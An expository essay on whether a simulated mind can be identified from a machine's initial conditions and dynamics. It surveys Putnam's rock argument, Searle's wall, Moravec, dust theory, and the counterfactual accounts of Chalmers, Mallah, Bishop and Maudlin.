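# Identifying a Simulated Mind from the Initial Conditions and Dynamics of Its Simulation

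## The question and the terms needed to state it

A computer simulates a physical system by storing numbers that represent the system's state at one moment and repeatedly updating them by a fixed rule. Meteorologists simulate weather this way, and in principle someone could simulate a human brain. Many computer scientists and philosophers think that a good enough simulation of a brain would have thoughts and feelings. If they are right, the mind depends on electrical states in a machine that looks nothing like a brain. Could an outsider who examined the machine work out which mind is there and what it is thinking?

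The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, described a program that simulates a person and the whole world around that person, running on a computer that gives no outward sign of what the person is going through. Weather simulations come with a second program that turns the internal numbers into pictures of clouds, but this simulation has no such program and no screen. Moravec also pointed out that events inside the simulation would unfold in the same way whether the data were charges on chips or marks on a tape, whether the numbers were binary or Roman, and whether the machine ran quickly or in fits and starts.

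So the outsider cannot count on recognising anything. Even perfect instruments would give her only an enormous table of voltages. She needs a way to translate the voltages into the states of a simulated brain, and reasons to prefer that translation to others. She also needs some reason to think that a thing in those states has a mind.

### States, rules and decodings

A *state* is a complete description of a system at one moment. The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state for every possible state, including states that never occur. The *initial conditions* are the state in which the system starts, and the *history* is the sequence of states it passes through. If a machine is deterministic and takes no outside input, its initial conditions and dynamics together determine its whole history. The dynamics can't be recovered from the history alone, because the history doesn't show what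 the rule gives for states the machine never enters.

These words apply to both the computer and the brain it simulates. A *decoding* maps the computer's physical states to the states of the computation or mind that someone takes them to carry. An *encoding* is the same relation in the other direction. Most decodings discard detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that ordinary physical descriptions give a system uncountably many states, while ordinary computational descriptions give it at most countably many, so the usual remedy is to group the physical states and map each group to one computational state. For example, a memory cell may count as 1 at both 0.9 volts and 1.1 volts.

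*Implementation* is the relation between a physical system and a computation it really carries out. Much of the argument in this field is over what "really" means here, and how to distinguish decodings that reveal a computation in the machine from those that are only ingenious descriptions of it.

Inferring a mind from a computation requires a further premise, usually *functionalism*, the view that a mental state's role in a system's organisation makes it the state it is, whatever the system is made of. On this view, pain is the state that injury typically causes and that in turn causes wincing, complaint and the wish for it to stop. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a survey of theories of consciousness, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) warn against confusing functionalism with computational functionalism, a narrower and better-known version on which the relevant roles are computational.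 A functionalist could instead hold that pain requires hormones and a body to regulate.

The last general term is *supervenience*. Mental facts supervene on physical facts if there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. Chandaria and colleagues distinguish a weaker form, in which this rule holds in the actual world under its laws of nature, from a stronger form, in which it holds in every possible world. The weaker form is enough for most purposes here, since the outsider is looking at an actual machine.

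### The condition that a decoding must meet

Write *T* for the physical rule that takes the machine from one state to the next, *F* for the rule of the abstract computation, and *d* for the decoding. Then for every physical state *s* that the decoding covers,

d(T(s)) = F(d(s)).

On the left, the machine takes a step and the outsider decodes the result. On the right, she decodes first and then works out the next abstract state by hand. Both must give the same abstract state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states this condition in words as the "simple mapping account" of computation and traces it to the philosopher Hilary Putnam.

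Engineers rely on this condition whenever they trust a calculator. *When does a physical system compute?* (2013) describes the cycle: someone encodes a problem in a physical device, lets the device run, and decodes its final state. Once experience has shown that the device's results agree with those worked out by hand, nobody needs to do the hand calculation. In *When does a control system compute?*, Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026) allow for real hardware by requiring the two results to agree only to within some error ε that suits the problem. They also hold that computing requires a "representational entity", a user for whom the physical states stand for something, though a bacterium can fill the role. It is not obvious who the user would be for a machine whose states nobody reads. Moravec suggests that a simulation with people in it contains its own observers.

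A two-bit counter shows what the condition does and does not determine. It steps through the states 00, 01, 10 and 11, then returns to 00. These states are usually read as the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3. If we invert every bit before reading, the same states represent 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| Physical step | Usual reading | Inverted reading |
|---|---|---|
| 00 to 01 | 0 to 1 | 3 to 2 |
| 01 to 10 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 1 |
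| 10 to 11 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 0 |
| 11 to 00 | 3 to 0 | 0 to 3 |

Under the usual reading, the device counts up, with *F* as "add one" and 3 wrapping round to 0. Under the inverted reading, it counts down, with *F* as "subtract one". For example, stepping the device from state 01 gives 10, which the inverted reading decodes to 1. Decoding 01 first gives 2, and subtracting one also gives 1. The other three states work too. Both decodings meet the condition at every state, so nothing about how the device runs favours either.

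Inverting the bits is also a legitimate way to read a circuit. Horsman and colleagues say of a single switch that calling "up" 1 and "down" 0 is "equally valid" with the opposite choice. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering gives a similar case with arithmetic. A circuit that takes 0001 and 0001 and returns 0010 appears to compute 1 + 1 = 2. With 0 and 1 swapped, it takes 14 and 14 and returns 13. Although 13 is not the sum of 14 and 14, the inverted circuit still follows a regular rule. It adds the two numbers, adds one more, and keeps only the lowest four bits.

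The condition excludes some decodings. Suppose someone reads only the left-hand bit of the counter. Then 00 and 01 both decode to 0, but 00 is followed by 01, which decodes to 0, and 01 is followed by 10, which decodes to 1. No rule *F* can send 0 to both 0 and 1, so this decoding fails. Reading only the right-hand bit succeeds, and the decoded state alternates between 0 and 1.

However, a decoding that gives each physical state its own label always meets the condition if the outsider is free to choose *F* afterwards, because she can relabel the states however she likes and let *F* be whatever the relabelled machine does. The condition is much stricter if she knows *F* beforehand. Of the 24 ways to assign the numbers 0 to 3 to the counter's four states, only four make it count up, and these differ in which physical state counts as zero. If she also knows that the count began at zero and that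 the device began in 00, only one assignment remains.

An outsider looking for a person is somewhere between these positions. She may know a lot about how brains work in general, which limits *F*, but not know which brain this is or how the machine encodes it.

### What the outsider might have to go on

Her chances depend on what evidence she has. The poorest kind is a single snapshot. If she learns only that the counter is in state 10, she cannot even apply the condition, because it relates one state to the next. (A snapshot detailed enough to include the wiring is another matter. Add the laws of physics and she can work out the dynamics from it.)

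A recorded history is better because she can check the condition at each step that took place, though only at those steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun through four successive temperatures. If the temperatures are labelled 0, 1, 0 and 1, the rock has gone through the same sequence as a logic gate that keeps reversing its own output. But if the rock is at the starting temperature in the evening, it may well cool down. The decoding fitted what happened in the morning but would have failed if the rock had cooled instead. Cases like this are the basis of *triviality arguments* for the claim that almost any physical system implements almost any computation under some decoding.

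With the full dynamics she also has the *counterfactuals*, the facts about what the machine would have done in a state or with an input that did not occur. She could learn these by watching only if the machine were very small. The counter visits all its states in four steps, but a 300-bit memory has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, and a running program enters only a tiny fraction of them. For a machine that large, she would have to get the dynamics from the circuit design and the physics of its components.

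Finally, she might know both the starting state and the past that produced it: the brain scan, the engineer who chose a file format, and the program that loaded the scan into that format. From an engineer's note that 11 means zero, she would learn how the designer read the counter. This evidence need not bear on anything the machine will do, because two engineers, one who wants to count up and one who wants to count down, could build counters that are physically identical from the moment they are switched on. It is disputed whether the engineers' intentions help make the computation what it is or only help an outsider guess what it is.

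### Three separate questions

"Can one tell which mind is there?" runs together several things that can have different answers.

1. Do the physical facts fix the mind?
2. Could someone with unlimited computing find the mind from those facts?
3. Could someone with feasible computing find it?

Whether the facts about the machine determine the mind is a question about supervenience, not about anyone's skill at decoding. If they don't, no amount of computing can find the single right answer, because there isn't one. The answer may also depend on which facts are included, since a mind might depend on the machine's past as well as its present state and dynamics.

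With unlimited computing, meaning no bound on time or memory, the outsider could write out every decoding up to some enormous length and test each against the condition. That still fails if two decodings pass every test and carry different minds. She therefore needs *identifiability*, which means that the available facts leave only one acceptable decoding, apart from differences of naming. The facts about the counter leave at least two, unless counting up and counting down are two names for the same thing. She also needs to know which computations go with which minds. Chandaria and colleagues base their framework on the assumption that a discoverable mapping exists from a system's properties to its experience. They set aside, without claiming to refute it, the view that the link is real but humans can never understand it. If that view is right, the physical facts could fix the mind and unlimited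 computing would still not help her identify it.

A computation is feasible if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, *n*. When *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2^*n* steps needs about 10^30, or some 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. The main concern here is an encrypted simulation, because trying every key would eventually reveal it, but nobody knows a fast way to reveal it without the key.

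Moravec wrote that a decoding beyond us today may become possible with faster computers or better mathematics, so it would be rash to dismiss one because nobody can carry it out. That seems right, but he also suggested accepting every mathematically possible decoding, which is a much larger step. We can agree that a mind may be present and very hard to find without agreeing that every decoding reveals one.

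### Who denies that there is a mind to find

All of this assumes that a simulated mind is possible, an assumption many people reject. Chandaria and colleagues break it into three claims: that a computer could in principle compute what the brain does, that someone could build the hardware to do it, and that the simulation would keep whatever organisation mental states depend on.

The physicist Roger Penrose denies that the brain is computable, because he thinks consciousness relies on physics that no algorithm can reproduce. Most critics instead dispute the claim about organisation. The philosopher John Searle argued that a simulated brain lacks the causal powers of a real one, just as a simulated stomach digests no food. The neuroscientist Anil Seth ties consciousness to the regulation of a living body. Integrated information theory ties it to how a system's physical parts constrain one another,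 and uses a quantity called Φ to measure how much of that constraint is lost when the system is divided. Chandaria and colleagues report an example in which a four-unit network has a Φ of 391.25, while a 117-unit computer that exactly simulates its output has a Φ below 6. On this theory, the outsider could decode the computer perfectly and still be wrong to credit it with the network's experience.

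Two papers apply the same denial to decoding itself. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) argues that symbolic computation is a "mapmaker-dependent description", because somebody who already has experiences must first divide continuous physics into meaningful symbols. It concludes that computation cannot produce experience. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion and holds that consciousness depends on physical processes with a metabolic basis. Neither paper rules out a conscious artefact, but both deny that running the right program would be enough to make one.

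Lerchner's argument relies on the same freedom to choose labels that lets us read the counter as counting up or down. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) accepts that labels depend on an observer but disputes what Lerchner concludes from this. Relabelling the states doesn't change their causal organisation. If we force the counter into state 10, it will go to state 11 next, whether we read it as counting up or down.

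## Why a single history can be read as any mind

An observer can read the rock in the morning sun as a logic gate because she picks labels to fit after it has warmed up. Hilary Putnam generalised this method into a proof in the appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). He concluded that every ordinary object carries out every computation of a certain kind, and that functionalism is therefore the wrong account of the mind. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, traces an early version of the idea to Ian Hinckfuss, who pointed out in the 1970s that a bucket of water in the sun has the functional organisation of a human being if one groups its states suitably.

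### Putnam's construction

Putnam worked with *finite-state automata*, abstract machines that have a finite list of states and a table giving the next state for each. His example takes no input and has two states, A and B. Its table sends A to B and B to A, so over seven steps it goes through the states ABABABA.

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) goes through the proof's four steps in detail before attacking it.

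1. Choose any object, say a rock, and any stretch of time, say 12:00 to 12:07.
2. Divide the time into seven minutes. The rock passes through a range of exact physical states in each minute. Call the range for the first minute p1, the next p2, and so on up to p7.
3. Work out on paper what the automaton does over seven steps, which is ABABABA.
4. Define A as "p1 or p3 or p5 or p7" and B as "p2 or p4 or p6".

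The rock is now in A for the first minute, B for the next, and so on to the end. At each step that took place, decoding the rock's next state gives the same result as decoding its present state and then applying the automaton's rule. The condition d(T(s)) = F(d(s)) therefore holds along this one history.

Nothing here depends on the choice of automaton. The same seven minutes also yield the two-bit counter.

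| Minute starting | Rock | Read as the alternating automaton | Read as the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | p1 | A | 00 |
| 12:01 | p2 | B | 01 |
| 12:02 | p3 | A | 10 |
| 12:03 | p4 | B | 11 |
| 12:04 | p5 | A | 00 |
| 12:05 | p6 | B | 01 |
| 12:06 | p7 | A | 10 |

For the counter, 00 is defined as "p1 or p5", 01 as "p2 or p6", 10 as "p3 or p7", and 11 as p4 alone. The same method gives a person if each state of the automaton is a complete state of a simulated brain. At a thousand updates a second, an hour of thought takes 3.6 million steps, so we divide an hour of the rock's existence into 3.6 million slices and match them to brain states in the same way.

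The proof needs two assumptions about physics. The more important one, which Putnam called the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior, is that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state at two different times. Suppose the rock returned at 12:02 to its state at 12:00. We could still read it as going through ABABABA, since both moments decode to A, but we couldn't read it as a counter, because one physical state would have to count as both 00 and 10. Putnam argued that this doesn't happen because electromagnetic and gravitational radiation from some natural clock reaches every ordinary object. Chalmers suspects that signals from several sources might occasionally cancel out, but he accepts the principle for the sake of argument. The proof would still be a strong result if it covered only objects that never repeat a state.

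Putnam's other assumption, the Principle of Physical Continuity, supports his claim that being in A *causes* the rock to enter B. He argued that a being with unlimited mathematical ability who knew that the rock was in A, and knew the conditions at its boundary, could use the principle to infer the rock's exact state. Given the laws of nature and the boundary conditions at later times, this being could then work out everything the rock does next.

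Chalmers sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would rule out "p1 or p3 or p5 or p7" as a real state, so he doesn't object to Putnam's grouping on those grounds. Ordinary computing also groups physical states, such as the slightly different voltages that all count as a 1. If Putnam's grouping is illegitimate, it must be for a more specific reason than that it combines different states.

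### What the rock contributes

The construction uses one history of the rock and one history of the automaton, and whoever writes the decoding must already know both. The rock contributes only distinct states, which a clock could also supply.

The decoding therefore can't tell anyone anything new about the computation. Suppose at 12:03 an observer wants to know what the counter will read at 12:05. Watching the rock won't help, because she can't assign p6 to a state of the counter until she has done the counting herself. Likewise, to find out what the person "in" the rock will say next, she must simulate that person somewhere else and then add the result to her decoding. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that someone who knew the mapping could in principle connect a monitor to a rock and display the output of a computation. The monitor would show the right output,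 but someone would have had to compute it before writing the mapping.

The construction also leaves out states the rock never entered. In Chalmers's terms, it reproduces only a "trace" of the automaton, the states the automaton goes through on one run. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that arguments of this type also assume the computation is a sequence of monolithic states. A whole brain state becomes a single label, like A, so nothing in the rock has to correspond to a particular neuron.

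Putnam recognised that an observer can't label inputs and outputs as freely as inner states, and that a rock has no eyes or vocal cords. For automata with inputs and outputs he therefore made a weaker claim, that any system with a given relation between input and output carries out every automaton with the same relation. Chalmers gives the example of two devices that answer zero to every number. The first does nothing else, while the second tests whether the number is prime before answering. Putnam's claim implies that the first device also carries out this test. What goes on inside a system would then make no difference, and functionalism would reduce to behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways.

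This limit doesn't apply to a sealed simulation of the kind Moravec described, because nothing enters or leaves it. Its computation has no inputs or outputs for the rock to match, so Putnam's original claim applies in full.

### Searle's wall

Two years after Putnam's book, Searle claimed in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a 1980s word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same formal structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs. Searle didn't explain how to find the pattern. He appears to have thought that a wall with enough molecules was bound to contain it, which would explain why the wall's size mattered to him. Putnam's recipe doesn't rely on the pattern already being there, because it constructs one by grouping states.

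Searle used the wall to argue against the claim that the brain is a digital computer. If stomachs, the solar system and the state of Kansas are all digital computers too, he argued, learning that the brain is one explains nothing about how it works. People often cite the wall against a different view, that a mind is a program. Searle believed he had already refuted that view with his Chinese Room argument, in which someone follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding any Chinese.

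Searle also conceded that a stricter definition of computation, requiring causal relations among the program's states, would probably stop the wall from running every program. He didn't think this would help his opponents, because his main claim was that physical states become 0s and 1s only when somebody assigns them that role. Similarly, we might find objects in nature that are shaped like chairs, but they function as chairs only for someone who uses them that way. If Searle is right, an outsider examining a computer can discover patterns of voltages, but any computation she finds there is one that she or some other user has assigned.

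### Moravec's lookup table

Putnam started with an object that nobody thinks has a mind. Moravec reached much the same construction by starting with a simulation he thought contained a mind and varying how a computer stores the simulation.

Suppose someone stops the simulation halfway, translates its data and program for a completely different computer, and restarts it. The people inside notice nothing. The new machine steps through different numbers, but a modified viewing program would draw the same pictures from them. In practice, a weather simulation's data can only be encoded so obscurely, because someone has to extract the forecast with a reasonable amount of computation. Moravec thought no such limit applies to a world with its own observers, since their experiences don't depend on anyone outside being able to observe them.

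He then noted that a decoding is usually a small, fast program, but mathematically it could also be an enormous lookup table that lists what an observer would see for every possible state of the machine. For any sequence of states and any sequence of views, some such table turns the first into the second. Moravec's example is a ticking clock and a book with an entry for each tick that describes the world at that moment. This is Putnam's construction with descriptions in place of A and B. Moravec added that the clock is unnecessary, because a reader can turn the pages at any speed.

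Decodings range in complexity from the small program to the giant table, and Moravec accepted them all because he saw no obvious point at which to stop. In his view, under the right decoding, the jostling of atoms in a rock is the working of a self-aware mind that makes complete sense to itself, even if nobody outside ever finds it.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from the lack of a sharp cutoff between the program and the table to the claim that both stand in the same relation to the machine they decode. Day and night are different even though no sharp boundary separates them. The lack of a cutoff shows only that any line we draw will be partly arbitrary. In the clock example, we could throw the clock away without losing any of the story, because the book contains all of it and the clock only ticks. Whether the size of a table gives a principled reason to reject it is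 a separate question.

Moravec anticipated the objection that one can interfere with a running simulation but not with a book. He replied that a book can contain alternatives, like the old teaching texts that sent readers to different pages depending on their answers. He regarded any interactive mechanism, including a human being, as a compact encoding of a script that covers every possible history of inputs. But such a script contains much more than a record of one history. To cover every sequence of 300 yes-or-no inputs, it would need as many endings as a 300-bit memory has states, and nobody could work them all out by observing a single history.

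### The library and the suffering in it

Moravec saw that the claim that everything contains every mind risks being empty. He compared the set of all decodings to a library of every possible book in the Roman alphabet, shelved alphabetically. A visitor chooses a stack by the book's first letter, a substack by its second, and so on. Each branch holds the book that consists of exactly the letters chosen so far, so finding a book takes as much effort as writing it. The library as a whole contains no information, though some of its books contain wonderful stories whose characters can appreciate their own existence.

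If Moravec is right, an outsider cannot identify which mind a machine carries, because the machine carries every mind, as does the table it stands on. Mental facts would still supervene on physical facts, but only because no two objects would ever differ mentally. More computing would let the outsider find more of the minds in the machine, but it would not help her single one out.

Moravec explained how all these minds could exist by appealing to Plato's view that mathematical objects are real whether or not anyone thinks about them. On this account, a mind is a set of abstract relationships, and a brain, a robot or a book is just a way of looking at it.

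Moravec drew a moral conclusion that he called scary. People who build simulations containing individuals in agony are not necessarily more wicked than novelists with unhappy characters, because "the suffering preexists in the underlying Platonic worlds; authors merely look on." He judged such acts by their effect on our own future: cruelty may warp those who watch it, and tortured minds might escape into data networks or physical bodies. He still thought it worse to mistreat a person than a character in a book, but only because the consequences are likely to be worse, not because the person's suffering is any more real.

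That conclusion depends on the steps before it. If running a program helps bring a mind into existence, then someone who trusted Moravec's argument and started a simulation of torture would add torture to the world.

### Dust theory

Putnam kept the rock's states in order and in one place, but Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) drops both requirements. The forum discussion *getting over dust theory* summarises the idea that if the world is just a succession of states, it shouldn't matter whether they occur one after another in the same location. According to dust theory, states scattered through space and time like dust can add up to a conscious life.

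In the novel, Paul Durham tests this on a "Copy", a simulation of himself. The computer jumps ahead ten seconds and then computes the skipped states backwards, while the Copy experiences time running forwards. The web essay *Dust* objects that no computer could produce the final state, including the Copy's memories of those ten seconds, without first computing the states in between.

In *The Dust Theory*, a set of answers to readers' questions, Egan agrees that this would almost certainly be impossible. He suggests that the computer could instead reach the final state by working through the intermediate ones in some obscure encoding. But if the encoding makes no difference to the Copy, as dust theory requires, the Copy would already have lived through the ten seconds in the normal order. Egan also accepts that the experiments prove nothing, because the Copy's starting state determines what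 it will remember, however the computer runs the simulation.

Egan says he takes dust theory "not very seriously", though he has yet to hear a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. Some readers told him that conscious states need a genuine causal connection. He answers that, under the theory, causality is nothing more than correlations between states.

Egan regards the orderliness of our world as strong evidence against dust theory in its pure form. He argues that if every arrangement of dust that contains observers were real, those with chaotic surroundings would outnumber those with uniform physical laws by billions to one, yet our world is far more orderly than our survival as observers requires. This argument assumes that we can count arrangements and should expect to be in a common kind. Moravec, whose ideas Egan calls "essentially identical" to dust theory, held that we are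 most likely to find ourselves in the simplest universes that can contain us. That would explain the order, but it requires simple worlds to carry more weight than complicated ones, and there is no reason why they should if every decoding is accepted equally.

### Refutation or discovery

Three claims cannot all be true:

- Carrying out the right computation is enough to have a mind.
- A rock carries out every computation.
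- A rock has no mind.

Putnam was sure that rocks are mindless and thought he had proved that they carry out every computation, so he rejected the claim that computation is enough for a mind. Bishop and Nasuto still use this argument, under the name "Dancing with Pixies", to reduce computational theories of consciousness to absurdity. Shagrir adds a version that is harder to dismiss because it concerns our own brains. If Putnam's theorem holds, each human brain implements infinitely many functional organisations, and each of us should have every possible mind at once.

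Moravec instead gave up the claim that the rock is mindless. He knew that common sense "screams" against this, but he compared us to people who hear an unfamiliar language and take it for gibberish. The comparison is poor because someone who learns a foreign language can use it to find out things she didn't know, whereas the book used to decode the rock contains only what its author put in.

Both men accepted that the rock really carries out the computation. Chalmers denies this, because a rock that went from state A to state B this time might not have done so under slightly different conditions.

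## What the full dynamics rule out

Chalmers reads the entry "A goes to B" in an automaton's table as a *strong conditional*, meaning that the system would go to B however it came to be in A. Putnam's rock doesn't satisfy strong conditionals even for the transitions it actually made. It is open to its surroundings, so a passing cloud at 12:03 might have sent it from p3 to some state other than p4. Chalmers also rejects Putnam's use of later boundary conditions to show that A causes B, because he thinks the rock's present state and the laws of nature must determine its next state by themselves.

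States that the rock never entered don't help either. If the table sends C to D but no run from A reaches C, an observer could label two of those unused states C and D, but she would have no reason to expect the first to lead to the second.

Chalmers therefore tightens the definition of implementation. Every state of the automaton must have at least one physical state that decodes to it, and the condition d(T(s)) = F(d(s)) must hold at all of those physical states, even those the system never enters. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* points out that computers are useful as general tools only because they are reliable in this way.

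### A clock and a dial

The stricter definition is still easy to meet. Chalmers shows that any object with a clock and a dial can meet it. The clock goes through a series of new states in the same order whatever happens around it, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. The dial can be as simple as a mark on a rock.

An automaton's table might send A to B, B to A, C to D and D to A. An observer can decode the clock and dial together.

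| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | A | B |

The actual run uses only the top row, because nobody touches the dial. If someone had set the dial to 2, the device would have gone from C to D and then to A, as in the table. The clock makes every step reliable, and the dial supplies physical states for the entries that the run never uses. As long as the clock doesn't run out of states, every strong conditional holds. The same method works for any finite-state automaton that takes no input.

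Chalmers concludes that automata of this kind are too simple to describe a mind. Each state has only one successor, so the states form chains that end in loops, and a clock can imitate any chain. A person could have acted differently if the world had gone differently. A wind-up toy or a videotape of that person's life might go through the same sequence of states, Chalmers writes, but it wouldn't be a cognitive system.

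### Adding inputs, then parts

If the automaton takes inputs, its table has an entry for every pair of state and input, so the system must be able to respond correctly to inputs it never receives. A clock can't do this because it ignores its inputs.

A device that keeps a list of its inputs and has a dial implements every automaton with the same relation between inputs and outputs as its own. Each possible sequence of inputs leaves the device in a different physical state, and the observer can label that state with whatever state the automaton would have reached by then. So a device that always answers zero would, with a list and a dial added, also implement an automaton that tests for primes before answering zero. Chalmers finds this counterintuitive, but he sees no easy way to avoid it as long as each state of the automaton is a single label.

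He therefore describes a state as a list of values, one for each part of the system, and calls the resulting model a *combinatorial state automaton*. Each part must occupy its own region of the physical system. A brain state is then a list with an entry for each neuron, and the decoding must get the interactions between neurons right. This account also works without inputs, so it covers a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed, and a sealed simulation like Moravec's.

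Putnam's seven-minute example covers only six transitions. A machine with ten parts and two possible values for each part has 2^10 = 1,024 states, so an implementation must reproduce 1,024 transitions. Each transition sets the next value of all ten parts, which makes 10,240 separate requirements. Adding a single yes-or-no input doubles the number of transitions and requirements.

The observer also has much less freedom if each part has its own region and each region has two physical values. If states are single labels, she can assign 1,024 labels to 1,024 physical states in 1,024! ways, a number with 2,640 digits. With separate regions, she has 3,628,800 ways to match parts to regions and 1,024 ways to choose which value in each region counts as 1, for a total of about 3.7 billion decodings. If someone picked the machine's transitions at random, the chance that any of these decodings would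 meet all 10,240 requirements would be less than one in 10^3,000.

If a real machine's wiring shows that each part responds only to itself and two neighbours, checking the machine takes 80 tests, eight for each part, rather than 10,240.

Chalmers found that an observer could still cheat if every part kept a full record of the earlier values of all the parts. With three parts, the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times their original length. No realistic system could store records that long. He still wanted a definition that excluded such systems in principle, perhaps by requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition.

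### Mallah's restrictions

Cheating is also possible with a small machine. Mallah's *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* gives the example of a weighing scale. Eight weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 grams sit beside it, and each has its own marked spot on the scale. Every combination of weights moves the pointer to a different position from 0 to 255. The decoding maps the pointer's position to "prime" if the total is prime and to "not prime" otherwise. With the 16-gram and 1-gram weights on the scale, the pointer reads 17, which decodes to "prime". All 256 conditionals hold, and every part has its own region. But the scale only adds weights, and whoever wrote the decoding tested which totals are prime.

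Mallah excludes this by limiting what a decoding can use. The physical variables behind a part must reveal no more about the earlier values that controlled it than the part's decoded value does. The pointer breaks this rule because its position shows exactly which weights are on the scale, whereas the answer "prime" does not. In a digital circuit that tests for primes, the output wire would have about the same voltage for 17 as for 19. Mallah also requires that the variables behind one part not reveal the present values of the other parts.

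He describes these rules as sufficient but stricter than necessary, and adds several exceptions. For example, small variations in a pointer's position are harmless if the decoding groups neighbouring positions into ranges. The prime numbers don't form a range, so this exception doesn't apply to the scale. He also allows a decoding to take its layout from how the parts interact. A heap of tangled switches can count as a grid if each switch responds to the right neighbours, wherever it lies.

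Mallah distinguishes the computation a system implements from its *run*, the sequence of decoded states that follows from the initial conditions while the system implements the computation. Two computers could use the same brain-simulation program with scans of two different people. Their dynamics would be the same, but their runs would differ, and Mallah allows that different runs may give rise to different mental states. An outsider who knew only the dynamics could learn what kind of mind the machine might have, but not whose mind it was.

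### Bishop's rejoinder

On Mallah's definition, a sequence of states counts as a run only if the system would also have behaved correctly from other states. Bishop (2002) argues in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that this requirement can't matter to experience.

He starts with a machine of Alan Turing's, a wheel that clicks round through three positions unless someone applies a brake. Each position has two possible successors, one with the brake on and one with it off. If the brake is known to stay off, each position has only one successor, and a simple counter can match the sequence. Similarly, if we fix the inputs over a finite time to a robot running a supposedly conscious program, the program follows a single path, and Putnam's labelling can reproduce that path in any open system. The labelling covers only one run, so it doesn't need ever-growing records.

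Bishop argues that the unused paths make no difference by adapting a thought experiment that Chalmers used to defend machine consciousness. A robot keeps looking at a red square while we replace steps in its program such as "if the input is red, go to B; otherwise go to C" with "go to B", one by one. The robot goes on reporting red, and its program ends up as a fixed sequence of steps. If its experience had faded along the way, Bishop says, deleting code that the robot never ran would have changed what it felt.

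Chalmers objected that the first robot is sensitive to its input and the last one isn't. Bishop answered that damage to a camera could freeze the stored image on a red square. The robot could then no longer respond to what was in front of it, but its program would read the same data as before, so its experience should be the same. In *Mechanical Bodies; Mythical Minds* (2004), he considers a critic's example of a machine that recognises strings of symbols. Such a machine must also be able to get other strings right, but Bishop sees no similar requirement in the idea of having a feeling.

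The camera example doesn't go far enough, because the damaged robot's program would still respond if someone changed the stored image, just as a blind person's visual cortex would respond if someone stimulated it. "If red, go to B" also differs from "go to B" during the actual run, because the first instruction makes the machine test its input, which is a physical event even if the answer is always the same. The talk *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* claims more generally, against Bishop, that computational states with different counterfactual properties must also differ in some of their actual properties. Even with every branch removed, a program still differs from a rock. If it adds two stored numbers, for example, the result depends on both.

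Mallah instead replies that the robot's experience may indeed fade without the robot noticing. If a brain's neurons were removed one at a time while, by extraordinary luck, the rest received exactly the signals that the missing ones would have sent, the rest would behave as before and the person would never notice a change. But the last few neurons can't support a whole mind, so experience must have shrunk along the way. Mallah accepts that his reply also undermines a common argument for machine consciousness, which relies on the claim that someone whose neurons were gradually replaced with silicon would notice no change.

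### Maudlin's idle machinery

In *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), the philosopher Tim Maudlin had already designed a machine that makes the problem harder. He begins with Klara, a clockwork computer whose memory is a row of water troughs, each full or empty. He supposes that running a certain program from a certain starting memory gives Klara a toothache. He then designs a second machine, Olympia, to carry out the same run with as little activity as possible.

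1. Record which trough Klara visits at each step, and rearrange the troughs in that order. If she returns to a trough, provide a second one and join the two with a pipe.
2. Replace Klara with an arm that moves along the row, filling and emptying troughs as she did. It pays no attention to what the troughs contain.
3. Beside each trough, place a copy of Klara in the state she was in at that step, with a wooden block jamming its gears.
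4. Put a float in each trough and connect it by a chain to the block. If the water level is ever different from Klara's original run, the float moves and pulls out the block. The arm stops and that copy of Klara takes over.

Olympia now does the right thing whatever her memory contains, so she is running the program. But if the memory starts as expected, no float moves and no copy of Klara does anything. Suppose the chains slowly rust until they would break if a float pulled them. The arm still moves exactly as before, but Olympia would no longer do the right thing if her memory had started differently. Someone who thinks the toothache depends on computation must therefore say that the toothache has stopped.

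Maudlin thinks this is absurd because he holds that experience at a given time depends only on physical activity at that time. That is a stronger claim than supervenience, which requires only that every mental difference come with a physical difference. A rusty chain differs physically from a sound one, so a mind could depend on the chain's condition without violating supervenience. Maudlin replies that the chain's influence would still be a mystery. If two recordings of every neuron in a brain matched exactly, a researcher would infer that the person had the same experience both times, even if someone had cut an unused connection between the recordings.

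*Computational Theories of Conscious Experience* describes a dilemma about whether a computer must be sensitive to inputs. If it need not be, rocks and pails of water can count as computing. If it must be, experience no longer seems to depend on activity alone.

Klein, in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, argues that computationalists can escape the problem by defining implementation in terms of a system's dispositions. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) reports that he also objects to Olympia herself, comparing her to an oracle machine, a computer that receives some answers from outside instead of working them out. Olympia's answers come from an earlier run of Klara. On this view, she isn't doing the kind of computation that consciousness might depend on, so her lack of a toothache would not count against computationalism.

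In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) keep the counterfactual requirement but count only possibilities that depend on parts active in the current run, such as a memory register that the system reads and writes at every step. They mistakenly describe Olympia's arm as idle, when the arm carries out the entire run and the copies of Klara are idle. Their criterion still excludes the copies. It also fits Maudlin's conclusion, which allows that computation may be necessary for a mind as long as the physical activity itself supports the counterfactuals.

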